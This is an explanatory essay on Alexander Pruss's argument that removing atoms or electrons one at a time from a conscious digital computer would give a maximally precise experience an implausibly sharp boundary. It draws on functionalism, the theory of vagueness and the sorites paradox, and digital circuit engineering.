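# The atom-removal argument against digital functionalism, and whether a maximally precise phenomenal state can have sharp boundaries

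## Functionalism, digital states and borderline cases

Digital functionalism is the view that a digital computer can have conscious experiences in virtue of its computational states, whatever physical states realise them. In a short blog post, *Against digital phenomenology*, Alexander Pruss (2021) challenges this view by imagining a computer that loses its atoms one at a time. His thought experiment relies on theories about what makes a state a mental state and theories about words such as "heap" and "bald", which seem to have no exact limits.

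### Experiences and the roles they play

A phenomenal state is a state there is something it is like to be in. For example, when someone looks up at a clear sky, light reaches the eye and the word "blue" may come to mind, but the blue also looks a certain way to that person. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define consciousness. Some experiences may be processes that take time, as Pruss allows in the discussion under his post, and "state" here covers them too.

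According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that a state's causal role determines which mental state it is. This role consists of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Pain is the entry's admittedly simplistic example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the state to end. Pain also tends to cause wincing or moaning, unless a stronger desire interferes. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres, the C-fibres, might play this role. If something else played it in a Martian built of silicon, the Martian would, on this view, also be in pain.

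The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mousetraps, which count as mousetraps because of what they do. Diamonds, by contrast, are defined by what they are made of, so a crystal of another substance is not a diamond, however hard and clear it is.

Many different physical states can play the same role, and each of them then realises the same mental state. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. It separates functionalism from the identity theory, on which each type of mental state is a type of brain state. However, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, point out that the fact that several materials can fill a role does not mean that every material can.

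Functionalists also disagree about how much of a system's inner workings belongs to its functional role. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar separates two camps with a well-known imaginary case, Blockhead, in which a computer replaces a person's brain. The computer looks up each incoming pattern of sensory signals in a gigantic set of spreadsheets and sends the muscles the signals listed beside it. The body behaves exactly as before. Input-output functionalists, including Pelczar, hold that a system whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as a human brain's has the same mental properties. Mainstream functionalists think that how the system gets from inputs to outputs also matters, and they can deny that Blockhead has a mind at all.

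However, both camps hold that systems with identical organisation have identical mental properties, and that systems with similar organisation have correspondingly similar ones, though they disagree about which organisation counts. This principle entitles functionalists to think that an experience can stay the same while the parts underneath it change.

### Organisation, computation and digital machines

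A functionalist can hold that experience depends on functional organisation without holding that this organisation is computational. Chandaria and colleagues describe a biological functionalist for whom the role of pain includes its effects on hormones and on the body's survival responses, which go beyond data processing. Computational functionalists hold the narrower view that the roles that matter are roles in processing information.

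Campero and colleagues show that one can accept computational functionalism without accepting that a digital machine could have experiences, and vice versa. Someone might think that computation fixes experience but that the computation has to be analog, which would rule out ordinary digital machines. Someone else might reject computational functionalism but still allow digital consciousness, provided the hardware has certain non-computational architectural features.

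Pruss takes digital functionalism to be the view that a digital computer has experiences and has them in virtue of its computational states. Someone could give up this view and still be a functionalist of another kind.

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed machine state functionalism, which identifies mental states with computational states defined by a table of rules. The table describes the whole machine, and each rule has the form "if the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I₁, it goes into state S₂ and produces output O₁." Since the rules don't specify a material, very different hardware can follow them. Most functionalists now define the functional roles of mental states in other ways, because a state in Putnam's table is a state of the entire system at once, but many theories still treat mental states as computational.

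The smallest example of a computational state is one stored bit. A digital circuit can hold a bit as a voltage. In the discussion under his post, Pruss takes a processor with specified levels of 0 to 0.8 volts for "low" and 2 to 3.3 volts for "high". Let low stand for 0 and high for 1. A circuit at 0.1 volts then stores a 0, and so does a circuit at 0.4 volts or at 0.75. Physically these are different states. Computationally they are one state, because the machine's logical description records only the 0. Likewise 2.1 volts and 3.2 volts are both a 1. (The specification assigns no logical value to anything between 0.8 and 2 volts.)

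Chandaria and colleagues describe this kind of grouping mathematically, as a many-to-one function from physical states to computational states. Call the function *g*. For the stored bit,

*g*(0.1 V) = *g*(0.4 V) = *g*(0.75 V) = 0.

The physical state determines the computational state, since a function gives one value for each argument. Knowing that the bit is 0, however, is not enough to work out the voltage. Philosophers say that the computational state *supervenes* on the physical state, meaning that the computational state cannot change unless the physical state does.

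The same idea applies to a whole computer, which holds many bits. Write *E*(*s*) for the phenomenal state, if any, of a machine in physical state *s*, and let *g*(*s*) now be the computational state of the whole machine. Digital functionalists are then committed to the claim that if *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′), then *E*(*s*) = *E*(*s*′), so a physical difference can't change the experience unless it changes the computational state.

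Systems can also be grouped more coarsely, by their inputs and outputs alone. Two programs that sort a list of names, one by bubble sort and the other by merge sort, would then belong to the same group. Computational functionalists, as Chandaria and colleagues present them, usually place experience at the level of the procedure. They think an input-output description may omit something that matters to experience, and that a full description of the hardware adds detail that does not matter.

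All this assumes that there is a fact about which computation a physical system carries out. The relation between the system and its computation is called implementation, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Campero and colleagues report that Putnam (in later work) and John Searle found no non-trivial way to determine which computation a physical system carries out, so the answer depends on the observer. Others, including David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini, disagree. They hold that the physical states have to be connected in the right way, for instance by causing one another in the pattern the program specifies, or because they would still have followed that pattern if the inputs had been different.

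### Heaps and borderline cases

The theory of vagueness begins with the sorites puzzle, which involves removing small things one at a time, such as grains of wheat from a pile of a million. The puzzle is usually attributed to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, and its name comes from the Greek word for a heap.

- A million grains make a heap.
- If *n* grains make a heap, then *n* − 1 grains make a heap.
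- So one grain makes a heap.

A million grains clearly make a heap. The small-step premise, that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, seems just as safe. But applying it 999,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

The same problem arises for "tall", "old" and "blue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for it. The cases must form a series ordered along the dimension that determines whether the term applies, such as number of grains or height. Neighbours in the series must differ so little that the term seems to apply to both if it applies to either, a feature philosophers call tolerance. The term must be true of the first member and false of the last.

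Most people first want to reject the small-step premise, and there is an independent reason to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, the logician George Boolos observed that a premise of this kind also implies ridiculous conditionals. For heaps, one would be "if a million grains make a heap, then one grain makes a heap".

But the rejection has a price. Write *H*(*n*) for "*n* grains make a heap". In classical logic, if the small-step premise is false, then for some number *n*,

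*H*(*n*) and not *H*(*n* − 1).

If the small-step premise is false, then somewhere in the series a single grain makes the difference between a heap and no heap. That is hard to believe of a word as vague as "heap". The paradox persists because it is difficult either to accept the premise or to reject it.

The focus is therefore on the borderline cases in the middle of the series. A borderline case is one to which a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and a term is vague when it has possible borderline cases. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of baldness. Picasso was clearly bald, the Count of Monte Cristo clearly is not, and some men fall in between. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, takes examples of terms without borderline cases from logic and mathematics.

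Ordinary ignorance can also make a case seem borderline. A boy may look borderline obese, but his mother can make progress by calculating his body mass index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases relative, since they are unclear only by one method of checking. Theories of vagueness are concerned with absolute borderline cases, which no method would settle.

Borderline cases seem to have borderline cases of their own. Twilight lies between day and night, but when does twilight begin? No minute stands out. Some moments are then borderline cases of being borderline, and this is higher-order vagueness. (Bobzien, in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, keeps it apart from the question whether the word "vague" is itself vague.)

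Higher-order vagueness means that adding a category of borderline cases does not solve the sorites paradox. Sorting piles into heaps, borderline heaps and non-heaps replaces one sharp line with two, and ordinary use of the word "heap" supports neither. Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness is real, and cite as evidence that nobody in ordinary life talks about borderline borderline cases. Its defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "million", as in "a million million", because the repetition is confusing, even though it is meaningful.

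Philosophers explain borderline cases in several ways. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that there is a sharp line but we cannot find out where it is. Supervaluationists think the meaning of our words is unsettled. Usage has never fixed how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, so the statement that a borderline man is bald is neither true nor false. Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so "this is a heap" can become slightly less true as grains are removed. Believers in metaphysical vagueness hold that the facts themselves can be unsettled, not just our words for them.

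### From "colour" to one exact shade

Vagueness differs from generality, though the two are easy to confuse. A general term covers many different things but need not be vague. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. "Red" is both general and vague, since it covers scarlet and crimson and shades into orange with no clear boundary.

Descriptions of an experience can be more or less general in the same way. If someone is looking at a painted wall, "seeing a colour" fits almost any experience they might have of it. "Seeing blue" rules out yellow and green, but it still covers both navy and sky blue, and for some shades towards purple, "blue" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. "Navy" is narrower but also has borderline cases.

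The last step is one exact shade, with its hue, brightness and saturation all fixed. Any shade that looks even slightly different is a different shade. The exact shade covers no range, so this step removes all generality, but it may not remove vagueness.

An experience includes more than a shade of blue. The blue fills a certain part of the visual field, and the person may also hear a faint hum or feel an ache in one knee. In a maximally precise phenomenal state, *M* for short, all of this is fixed as exactly as the shade, so any difference in what the state is like would make it a different state. Pruss grants that it can be vague whether someone is seeing blue or purple. *M* is a much more demanding case because it allows no variation in what the experience is like.

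Suppose a computer in *M* changes in steps as small as the loss of a single atom until it is clearly no longer in *M*. Must *M* end at one particular step? Or could *M* lack a sharp boundary because it is vague either what the experience is like or whether the computer has it?

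## The argument from removing atoms, premise by premise

Pruss thinks that *M* must end at one particular step. His post of 22 September 2021 starts from multiple realisation. A computer that loses a single atom will usually stay in the same computational state, and if its experience depends on that state, its experience stays exactly the same too.

He then supposes that a digital computer is in *M* and loses an atom that makes no difference to *M*, then another, and so on. This can't continue for ever, because eventually nothing would be left to have an experience. At some point, losing one atom must end *M* and put the computer into another phenomenal state or none. Pruss accepts that it can be vague whether someone has a pain or an itch, but he denies that it can be vague whether someone is in *M*, so the change must be sharp. Yet he writes that its exact physical location "seems like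 it will have to be implausibly arbitrary". He tentatively suggests that functionalists should make experience depend on analog states.

### The steps

Pruss does not number his premises. In order, the argument runs:

1. Machines in the same computational state are in exactly the same phenomenal state (digital functionalism).
2. A removal sequence runs from a machine in *M* to no atoms at all.
3. So some machine in the sequence is the last one in *M*.
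4. It can never be vague whether a system is in *M* (the precision premise).
5. So there is a sharp boundary: *M* is definitely present before a single removal and definitely absent after it.
6. No physical point in the sequence is a credible place for *M* to end (the arbitrariness premise).
7. So digital functionalism is in trouble.

Nobody has to be able to carry out these removals on a running computer. The sequence is an ordered list of possible physical states, and the argument compares each state with its neighbour. If an experience takes time, each entry in the list can be a short stretch of the machine's activity. (Pruss later said that he should have removed electrons, which would change the voltage of a stored bit, but the logic is the same.)

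*M* can end while the machine is still conscious. If the blue it sees became very slightly paler, *M* would end, but the machine would still see blue. Even someone who thinks single atoms have experiences can agree that *M* ends somewhere, as long as no lone atom is in *M*.

### A last step and a sharp one

Write *M*(*n*) for "after *n* removals, the machine is in *M*". *M*(0) is true, and *M*(*n*) is false when no atoms are left. So there are some numbers of removals after which the machine is not in *M*. Any such collection of whole numbers has a smallest member, which mathematicians call the least number principle. Let the smallest be *k* + 1. It isn't 0, because the machine starts in *M*. Therefore

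*M*(*k*) and not *M*(*k* + 1).

If *M* stopped and later returned, there would be a second break further on, but one break is enough.

The same proof works for heaps, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the line-drawing form of the sorites paradox. The existence of a last machine in *M* is therefore a weak result, because classical logic implies a last case for any term that is true at the start of a series and false at the end, however vague the term is.

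Supervaluationists accept the proof for heaps and still deny that "heap" has a sharp boundary. Suppose that usage leaves it open whether the smallest heap has four, five or six grains. Each way of settling the matter gives a smallest heap, so "there is a smallest heap" is true on all of them. But "the smallest heap has four grains" is true on only one, and the same goes for five and six. There is definitely a smallest heap, yet no number of grains is definitely its size. For *M*, the corresponding claims are:

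- Definitely, for some *n*, *M*(*n*) and not *M*(*n* + 1).
- For some *n*, definitely *M*(*n*) and definitely not *M*(*n* + 1).

Only the claim that begins "For some *n*" describes a sharp boundary. The precision premise, rather than the least number principle, establishes that claim. According to the premise, the machine is either definitely in *M* or definitely not in *M* after any number of removals. After *k* removals it is in *M*, so it can't be definitely not in *M* and must be definitely in *M*. By the same reasoning, it is definitely not in *M* after *k* + 1 removals. The step from a last machine in *M* to a sharp boundary is therefore valid, but only with the precision premise.

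Degree theorists who give up classical logic for vague terms might object to the proof that there is a last heap. They can't use this objection against Pruss unless they also reject the precision premise. If every statement of the form *M*(*n*) is completely true or completely false, they have no intermediate degrees of truth to appeal to.

### Why digital functionalism matters

The steps from the removal sequence to the sharp boundary don't involve computation, so they also apply to a human brain. Suppose *M* is the exact experience a person is having, and atoms are removed from their brain one at a time. If it can't be vague whether the person is in *M*, then the removal of a single atom must end *M*, as it does in the computer case.

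Two published arguments about consciousness raise difficulties that aren't specific to digital computers. Antony, in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), argued that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are all false. He meant versions that connect consciousness with complex physical or functional properties. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, raises a similar difficulty for the leading analyses of consciousness, which use vague terms and so can't be exactly right if consciousness itself isn't vague.

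Digital functionalism matters to Pruss's argument because it allows *M* to last through a very large number of removals. Digital functionalists have to say that *M* lasts as long as the computational state stays the same. If instead every physical difference, however small, made some difference to experience, *M* would end when the first atom was removed. That boundary would be perfectly sharp, but nobody would wonder why it fell there, since every other removal would change the experience too.

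A kilogram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, and removing them all at one per second would take about fifty million times the age of the universe. The transistors on an ordinary chip occupy a thin layer near the surface, and much of the silicon underneath is there mainly as support, so an enormous number of atoms could be removed before any bit changed. Eventually, removing one more atom ends *M*, and it is natural to ask why that removal made a difference when so many earlier ones did not.

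Digital functionalism also has a consequence that Pruss does not draw out. If experience depends only on computational state, the machine's phenomenal state can't change unless its computational state does. A digital functionalist who accepts a sharp end to *M* must therefore accept that removing a single atom can change the machine's computational state. (The computational state can also change without affecting *M*, because some of the machine's bits may have nothing to do with it.)

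This would be odd to believe about a pocket calculator. As its circuit deteriorates, it seems natural to say that at some stage it is vague whether the circuit still stores a 1, and little depends on the answer. But if *M* depends on that 1, and it is vague whether the circuit stores it, it is presumably also vague whether the machine is in *M*, which contradicts the precision premise. Digital functionalists therefore can't accept both the precision premise and the ordinary view that implementation has borderline cases, at least for *M*. Showing this conflict doesn't require judging whether a particular boundary would be arbitrary.

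The arbitrariness premise is less clear. It could mean that *M* ends at none of the points in the sequence. That would contradict the sharp boundary, and we would have to reject an assumption, though logic alone wouldn't determine which one. We could reject digital functionalism, the precision premise, or the assumption that the machine was ever in *M*.

Pruss's own wording is weaker. He says only that the point of transition seems implausibly arbitrary, and on this reading the last step isn't a deduction. In a fair lottery with 10²⁵ tickets, it would be foolish to expect any particular ticket to win, yet one does. Likewise, *M* could end at some atom even though it was very unlikely to end at that one. To challenge digital functionalism, Pruss also needs the claim that nothing could explain why *M* ends at one point and not at its neighbour.

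### The order of removal

Pruss says that eventually the computer reaches a point where removing *any* atom would change its experience. This follows from his set-up, because the machine has finitely many atoms. If we remove only atoms it can lose without changing the experience, we must eventually reach a machine that can't lose any atom without leaving *M*. This is more than the argument needs, since a sharp boundary requires only one removal that ends *M*, and every order of removal contains one.

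A toy machine shows the difference. It has seven atoms, three in its case and four in its circuit, and it is in *M* as long as at least two circuit atoms remain. *M* ends with the sixth removal if the case atoms are removed first, but with the third if the circuit atoms are. Pruss's route, which takes only harmless atoms, always leads to two circuit atoms and nothing else, and removing either of them would end *M*.

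So the number of atoms removed before *M* ends depends on the order of removal, and even seven atoms allow 5,040 orders. If someone asks why *M* should end at the third atom, the answer may simply be that they began with the circuit. But there is a stronger objection to the boundary as arbitrary. In the toy machine, one rule, "at least two circuit atoms", fixes the boundary for every order, and a critic can ask why the rule requires two and not three. For a real computer, the corresponding boundary divides all the physical states that realise *M* from all those that don't. Each order of removal crosses it somewhere, and the critic wants to know why the boundary has the shape it has.

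### Swizzle sticks, logs and people

Peter Unger was removing atoms from things long before Pruss, but he did it in order to show that the things didn't exist. Grim, in *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously*, quotes his argument about swizzle sticks, the small rods that people use to stir drinks. Unger sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- There is at least one swizzle stick.
- Any swizzle stick consists of more than one atom, but only finitely many.
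- Removing one atom from a swizzle stick, or a few, in the most harmless way possible, never makes the difference to whether a swizzle stick is there.

If the small removals never make a difference, there should still be a swizzle stick when fewer than two atoms are left. Unger keeps the claims about atoms and denies that there are swizzle sticks. *There are no ordinary things* (Unger 1979) extends this reasoning to ordinary objects generally, including logs. Rettler's *Mereological Nihilism and Puzzles about Material Objects* gives a version for stones that adds atoms instead of removing them. Nothing with fewer than two atoms is a stone, and adding one atom never turns a non-stone into a stone. So no number of atoms makes a stone, and there are no stones.

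Both versions follow the pattern of the ordinary sorites, assuming that one atom never makes a difference and deriving a contradiction or an absurdity. Pruss says only that removing one atom *usually* makes no difference to whether something is in *M*, and he argues that at some point it must. If he reasoned like Unger, he would conclude that nothing is ever in *M*. Instead he accepts that *M* ends with the removal of a single atom and objects to where that boundary would have to be.

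In *Why There Are No People*, Unger also explains which terms are open to his argument, using an invented word, "nacknick", for objects shaped roughly like a sample. Anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, but things with very different shapes are not. A series of a billion tiny changes of shape can connect the sample to something that clearly isn't a nacknick. The rule about minute differences makes that last object a nacknick as well, so the word is inconsistent and, like "perfectly square triangle", applies to nothing. Unger thinks "person" has the same defect.

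He says this only about terms like "bumpy", which tolerate minute differences. "Absolutely flat" doesn't, since one tiny bump can stop a surface from being absolutely flat. Pruss treats *M* as a term like "absolutely flat", so Unger's reasoning doesn't apply to it.

The comparison with flatness also shows what is strange about the boundary of *M*. A tiny bump ends absolute flatness because flatness is a matter of shape and a bump changes the shape. The exactness of *M* concerns what an experience is like, whereas each removal changes what a machine is made of. According to digital functionalists, most of these physical changes make no difference to what the experience is like. The exactness of *M* therefore doesn't explain why one of them should end *M*.

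Philosophers have answered Unger in ways that don't easily apply to Pruss's argument. Grim points out that the argument about swizzle sticks relies on bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. In *Nostalgia for the ordinary* (1979), Sanford responds to Unger's claim that only some kind of miracle could block his arguments by saying that no miracle is necessary if we give up bivalence. A functionalist could give up bivalence for statements about *M*, but only by denying the precision premise, which implies that every such statement has a definite truth value.

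A different argument from Grim is more useful to functionalists, although it is about language rather than experience. Suppose we replace "swizzle stick" with the more exact "swizzle stick of 5 × 10²³ atoms". Removing one atom now obviously changes whether the term applies. But adding a precise number to a vague term doesn't remove the vague term. A swizzle stick with exactly that many atoms is still a swizzle stick, so if the original argument shows that there are no swizzle sticks, it also shows that there are none with 5 × 10²³ atoms.

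"Maximally precise phenomenal state" might have the same weakness. Any machine in *M* has an experience, so if it can be vague whether a machine has any experience, it can be vague whether the machine is in *M*, even though *M* is exact in every respect. Pruss supports the precision premise by contrasting *M* with loosely described states such as seeing blue. The contrast shows that *M* specifies exactly what the experience is like, but not that there is always a definite fact about whether a machine is having it.

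Others have found something like the precision premise attractive. In *Representationalism and the Problem of Vagueness*, Perkins and Bayne use the claim that phenomenal consciousness is precise to raise a problem for representationalism, which closely connects the character of an experience with how perception represents the world. They say the problem arises if perceptual representation is vague.

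But one can also start from arbitrariness and reach a conclusion that Pruss would reject. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* presents this reasoning as one side of a paradox. If physicalism is true, some physical state determines consciousness, and the usual candidates, such as integrated information processing, come in degrees. Any sharp cut-off would be arbitrary, so some mental states must be neither determinately conscious nor determinately not conscious. Pruss agrees that a sharp cut-off would be arbitrary, but he rules out borderline cases, so he has to reject another assumption.

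### What kind of objection it is

Campero and colleagues' classification of objections to digital consciousness helps specify what he blames. They sort objections by strength and by level, using three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr. An objection may concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, which algorithm it uses to produce them, or how its physical parts are organised. Degree 1 objections say that consciousness depends on something besides computational structure, but leave open whether digital systems are conscious. Degree 2 objections point to serious practical obstacles, and degree 3 objections say that digital consciousness is impossible.

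Pruss's argument is not among their fourteen examples. The closest is the objection that consciousness requires analog processing, which they place at the level of algorithms and give degree 3. They support it with evidence about brains, such as the importance of the exact timing of nerve impulses in smell. They also cite mathematical results showing that analog computers can solve some differential equations that no discrete machine can. Pruss prefers analog states because he wants a kind of state that changes with the slightest physical change, so that *M* does not last through trillions of removals and then stop. His reason does not depend on what analog machines can compute.

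His conclusion is also weaker than the analog objection as Campero and colleagues classify it. In the discussion under the post, he says that all computers are analog at the macroscopic scale, and that a conscious computer's analog state would underlie its experience. A laptop could then be conscious, but not because of its 0s and 1s. By their standard, this is closest to degree 1. If the argument works, it counts against the claim that digital computational states are enough for experience. It is compatible with conscious digital hardware, and with a computational functionalism that counts analog processes as computations. Someone who thinks all computation is digital would have to treat it as an objection to computational functionalism itself.

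The taxonomy includes a similar objection, the "slicing problem", which goes back to Nick Bostrom. In it, an engineer gradually adds insulation inside a computer's wires until there are two separate computers running the same program. Computational functionalists should say there are now two identical experiences where there used to be one. Bostrom argues that similar tricks could produce a fractional number of experiences. Pruss's thought experiment also involves small physical changes that add up while the program stays the same, but it is about whether one particular experience is still there rather than how many experiences there are.

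Each part of his argument has its likely opponents:

| Claim | Who would deny it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sameness of computational state brings exact sameness of experience | Identity theorists, biological functionalists, and functionalists who require analog computation | Experience depends on physical or analog features that the 0s and 1s leave out |
| The sequence starts with a machine in *M* | Anyone who thinks that digital computers can't have experiences | There is no *M* to lose |
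| The sequence ends without *M* | Perhaps a dualist who thinks that experiences can occur without bodies | A digital functionalist can't agree, because without atoms there is no computational state |
| Some machine is the last one in *M* | Some degree theorists, and others who give up classical logic for vague terms | The proof may fail for vague terms, but this is relevant only if it can be vague whether a machine is in *M* |
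| It can never be vague whether a system is in *M* | Philosophers who think that consciousness has borderline cases | *M* may be exact while there is no definite fact about whether a machine has it |
| No point in the sequence is a credible place for *M* to end | Functionalists who think that *M* ends where the machine stops working properly, and perhaps epistemicists | A malfunction could explain the boundary, or there could be a boundary that we can't locate, as epistemicists believe there is for heaps |
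| An arbitrary boundary is a problem for digital functionalism in particular | Functionalists who think that brains have the same problem | The proof of a sharp boundary never mentions computation |

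## What removing electrons does to a stored bit

An atom carries no net charge, so removing one from a computer's casing doesn't change any voltage in the machine. Removing an electron from a wire makes the wire slightly more positive and raises its voltage, which is why Pruss came to prefer electrons for the argument.

Suppose that *M* depends on a bit that is currently 0, and that the bit's voltage rises to 0.9 volts, just above the 0.8-volt maximum for a 0 in the datasheet for Pruss's processor. According to the datasheet, the computational state is now undefined. Pruss doesn't think *M* has to end there, because the circuit would probably keep working, and a manufacturer's specification can't determine which physical states give rise to an experience. By 2 volts, where the high range starts, the bit is no longer 0 and *M* has ended. He asks what determines the exact point in between at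 which *M* ends.

### Why there is a gap between 0 and 1

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a lecture on computer engineering, begins with a system that has no gap between valid voltages. It stores the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage, from 0 volts for black to 1 volt for white, with greys in between. A circuit that copies the picture never outputs exactly the voltage it receives. Every voltage stands for some shade, so the error can't be detected from the copy alone. The errors add up with each copy and blur the picture.

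Digital circuits avoid this by letting a wide range of voltages stand for one value. Engineers use two thresholds with a "forbidden zone" between them, because a circuit that sorted voltages correctly right up to a single threshold would need precision parts and tightly controlled conditions. The simpler scheme, a single threshold with 0 below it and 1 above it, would give every voltage a logical value and give a functionalist an exact line to point to. With two thresholds, the design rules allow a circuit that receives a voltage in the forbidden zone to treat it as a 0 or as a 1, to treat the same voltage differently on another occasion, or to produce no valid output.

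Another adjustment protects bits as they travel between gates, the small circuits that carry out single logical operations. If a gate sends a voltage near the top of the low range, electrical noise can push it out of that range before it reaches the next gate. Gates therefore have to send voltages within narrower ranges than they accept. The lecture's example is an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. It accepts voltages up to 1 volt as a 0 and voltages from 3 volts as a 1, but it sends 0s at no more than 0.5 volts and 1s at no less than 3.5 volts. These half-volt differences are called noise margins.

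These rules also make gates repair damaged signals. Suppose a 0 leaves one gate at 0.5 volts and picks up 0.4 volts of noise. The next gate, an inverter, receives 0.9 volts, which still counts as a 0, and sends out a 1 of at least 3.5 volts. A second inverter turns that 1 back into a 0 of at most 0.5 volts, without the added noise.

Signal restoration gives digital functionalists some support, because it gives their grouping of voltages a basis in the hardware. Downstream circuits respond to 0.1 volts and 0.4 volts in almost the same way.

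### A steep slope instead of a step

A transfer curve is a graph of a gate's output voltage against its input voltage. A real inverter's curve is continuous, almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. MIT's *Electronic Devices and Circuits* (2000) gives an ideal inverter a curve with a vertical drop. Its output is the full supply voltage for every input below a certain switching point and zero for every input above it. If real inverters behaved like this, a single electron could move a wire's voltage across the exact switching point.

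The design rules require the steep part of the curve. In the MIT OpenCourseWare example, the output must fall from at least 3.5 volts to at most 0.5 as the input rises from 1 volt to 3, so it falls by an average of at least 1.5 volts for each volt the input rises. Engineers call this ratio the gain, and restoration is impossible unless the gain exceeds 1 somewhere on the curve.

The curve does have some special points. One is the switching point, which for a real inverter is the input voltage at which the output equals the input. Two others are the points where the slope is −1. UMBC's *DC and AC Response*, a set of university lecture notes on chip design, recommends setting the logic levels there to make the noise margins as large as possible. On the flatter side of such a point the gate shrinks a small error in its input, and on the steeper side it magnifies it, so this may be the most natural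 place on the curve to say that the 0s end. But the change is gradual. The gate might pass on 99.9 per cent of a small error just before that point and 100.1 per cent just after it.

Different gates also have different curves, even when the same wire feeds them. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport considers a machine in which 0 volts represents 0 and 5 volts represents 1. If a wire in it is at 2.5 volts, some circuits may treat it as a 0 and others as a 1. So anyone who takes the switching point to be the true end of the 0s still has to decide which gate's switching point to use.

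### Counting electrons

A worked example shows how little one electron contributes. Assume, purely for illustration, that the wire storing the bit has a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, or 10⁻¹⁵ farads. Capacitance is charge per volt, so removing one electron raises the voltage by

1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ farads ≈ 0.00016 volts,

or about 0.16 millivolts. Let the bit start as a 0 at exactly 0 volts, and suppose for now that nothing replaces the missing electrons. With Pruss's logic levels, the removals go as follows.

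| Electrons removed | Voltage | Logical value in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 V | 0 |
| 4,993 | just under 0.8 V | 0 |
| 4,994 | just over 0.8 V | none |
| 5,617 | about 0.9 V | none, though Pruss expects the circuit to work |
| 12,483 | just under 2 V | none |
| 12,484 | just over 2 V | 1 |

The bit stays in the low band for about 5,000 removals and takes about 7,500 more to reach the high band. The 4,994th removal carries it past the exact upper limit of the low band, but the manufacturer chose that limit for the datasheet. If the manufacturer had chosen 0.7 volts, the bit would have crossed the limit about 620 removals earlier. The 4,994th removal raises the voltage in the wire by 0.16 millivolts, the same as the 4,993rd. Even in the middle of the undefined band, at a gain of 1.5, one more removal shifts the next gate's output by only about a quarter of a millivolt.

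However, gains multiply along a chain of gates. If four gates in a row each have a gain of 10, a difference of 0.16 millivolts at the start becomes 1.6 volts at the end, which is enough to turn a low voltage into a high one. A single electron could therefore change what a later part of the machine does. It would be arbitrary to say that the stored bit stops being a 0 when the next gate responds to it as a 1, because nothing about the stored voltage favors checking after one gate instead of four, and the change looks sharper after more gates.

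The assumed capacitance can be compared with published estimates of the charge needed to flip a real bit. Engineers need these estimates because a neutron produced by a cosmic-ray collision can strike a chip and leave enough charge in a memory cell to flip its bit. The smallest charge that does this is the cell's critical charge. Shivakumar, Kistler and colleagues (2002), in *Modeling the Impact of Device and Pipeline Scaling on the Soft Error*, calculated it for static memory cells, the kind used in processor caches. Their values fall from 146 femtocoulombs (about 910,000 electrons) for the chips of 1992 to 0.67 femtocoulombs (about 4,200 electrons) for those they expected in 2011. *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) attributes the decline to lower supply voltages and smaller transistors.

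The figure of 4,200 is close to the example's 5,000 partly by luck. Shivakumar and colleagues expected the smallest cell to run on 0.6 volts, whereas Pruss's logic levels suit a machine that runs on 3.3 volts. The cell that Shivakumar and colleagues modelled with a 3.3-volt supply has a critical charge of 48.8 femtocoulombs, or about 305,000 electrons. On such hardware, the stretch in which removals make no difference would be far longer than in the example.

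The transfer curve has no exact boundary, but Shivakumar and colleagues' model has one for a burst of current that rises quickly and dies away more slowly. Such a burst flips a memory cell if it carries at least a certain amount of charge, called the critical charge, and not otherwise. The critical charge would be different for a burst with different timing, and we can infer little from it about a cell that starts with some electrons missing. It is also not a measure of how long the cell takes to flip.

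### Between two stable states

A static memory cell stores its bit in a loop of two inverters, each feeding the other. If the first outputs a 0, the second outputs a 1, which keeps the first at 0. The loop also replaces lost charge, so a cell that lost one electron at a time, with pauses in between, would remain a 0 indefinitely. The argument against digital functionalism still applies, because the removal sequence is a list of possible states. Each state can be a machine that starts with a certain number of electrons missing, and one can ask what its loop does next.

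From most starting voltages, the loop quickly returns to a firm 0 or flips to a firm 1. At one voltage in between, the two inverters hold each other in balance, which a later lecture in the MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) course calls the metastable state. The loop is then like a ball balanced on a ridge. The slightest push sends it down one side or the other, but the closer it starts to the top, the longer it takes to roll off. Since the loop can start arbitrarily close to the balance point, it can hover for an arbitrarily long time.

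Better components wouldn't prevent this. Chip-design slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics cite a 1981 theorem by Marino that any circuit with two stable states can take arbitrarily long to settle. The states that settle quickly to 0 and those that settle quickly to 1 form two separate regions, and any continuous path between them has to pass through states that belong to neither.

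A hovering circuit's voltage is in the forbidden zone, so the gates it feeds behave unpredictably. In the most common type of chip, the transistors that connect such a gate to the power supply and to ground both conduct at once, so the chip's power consumption jumps.

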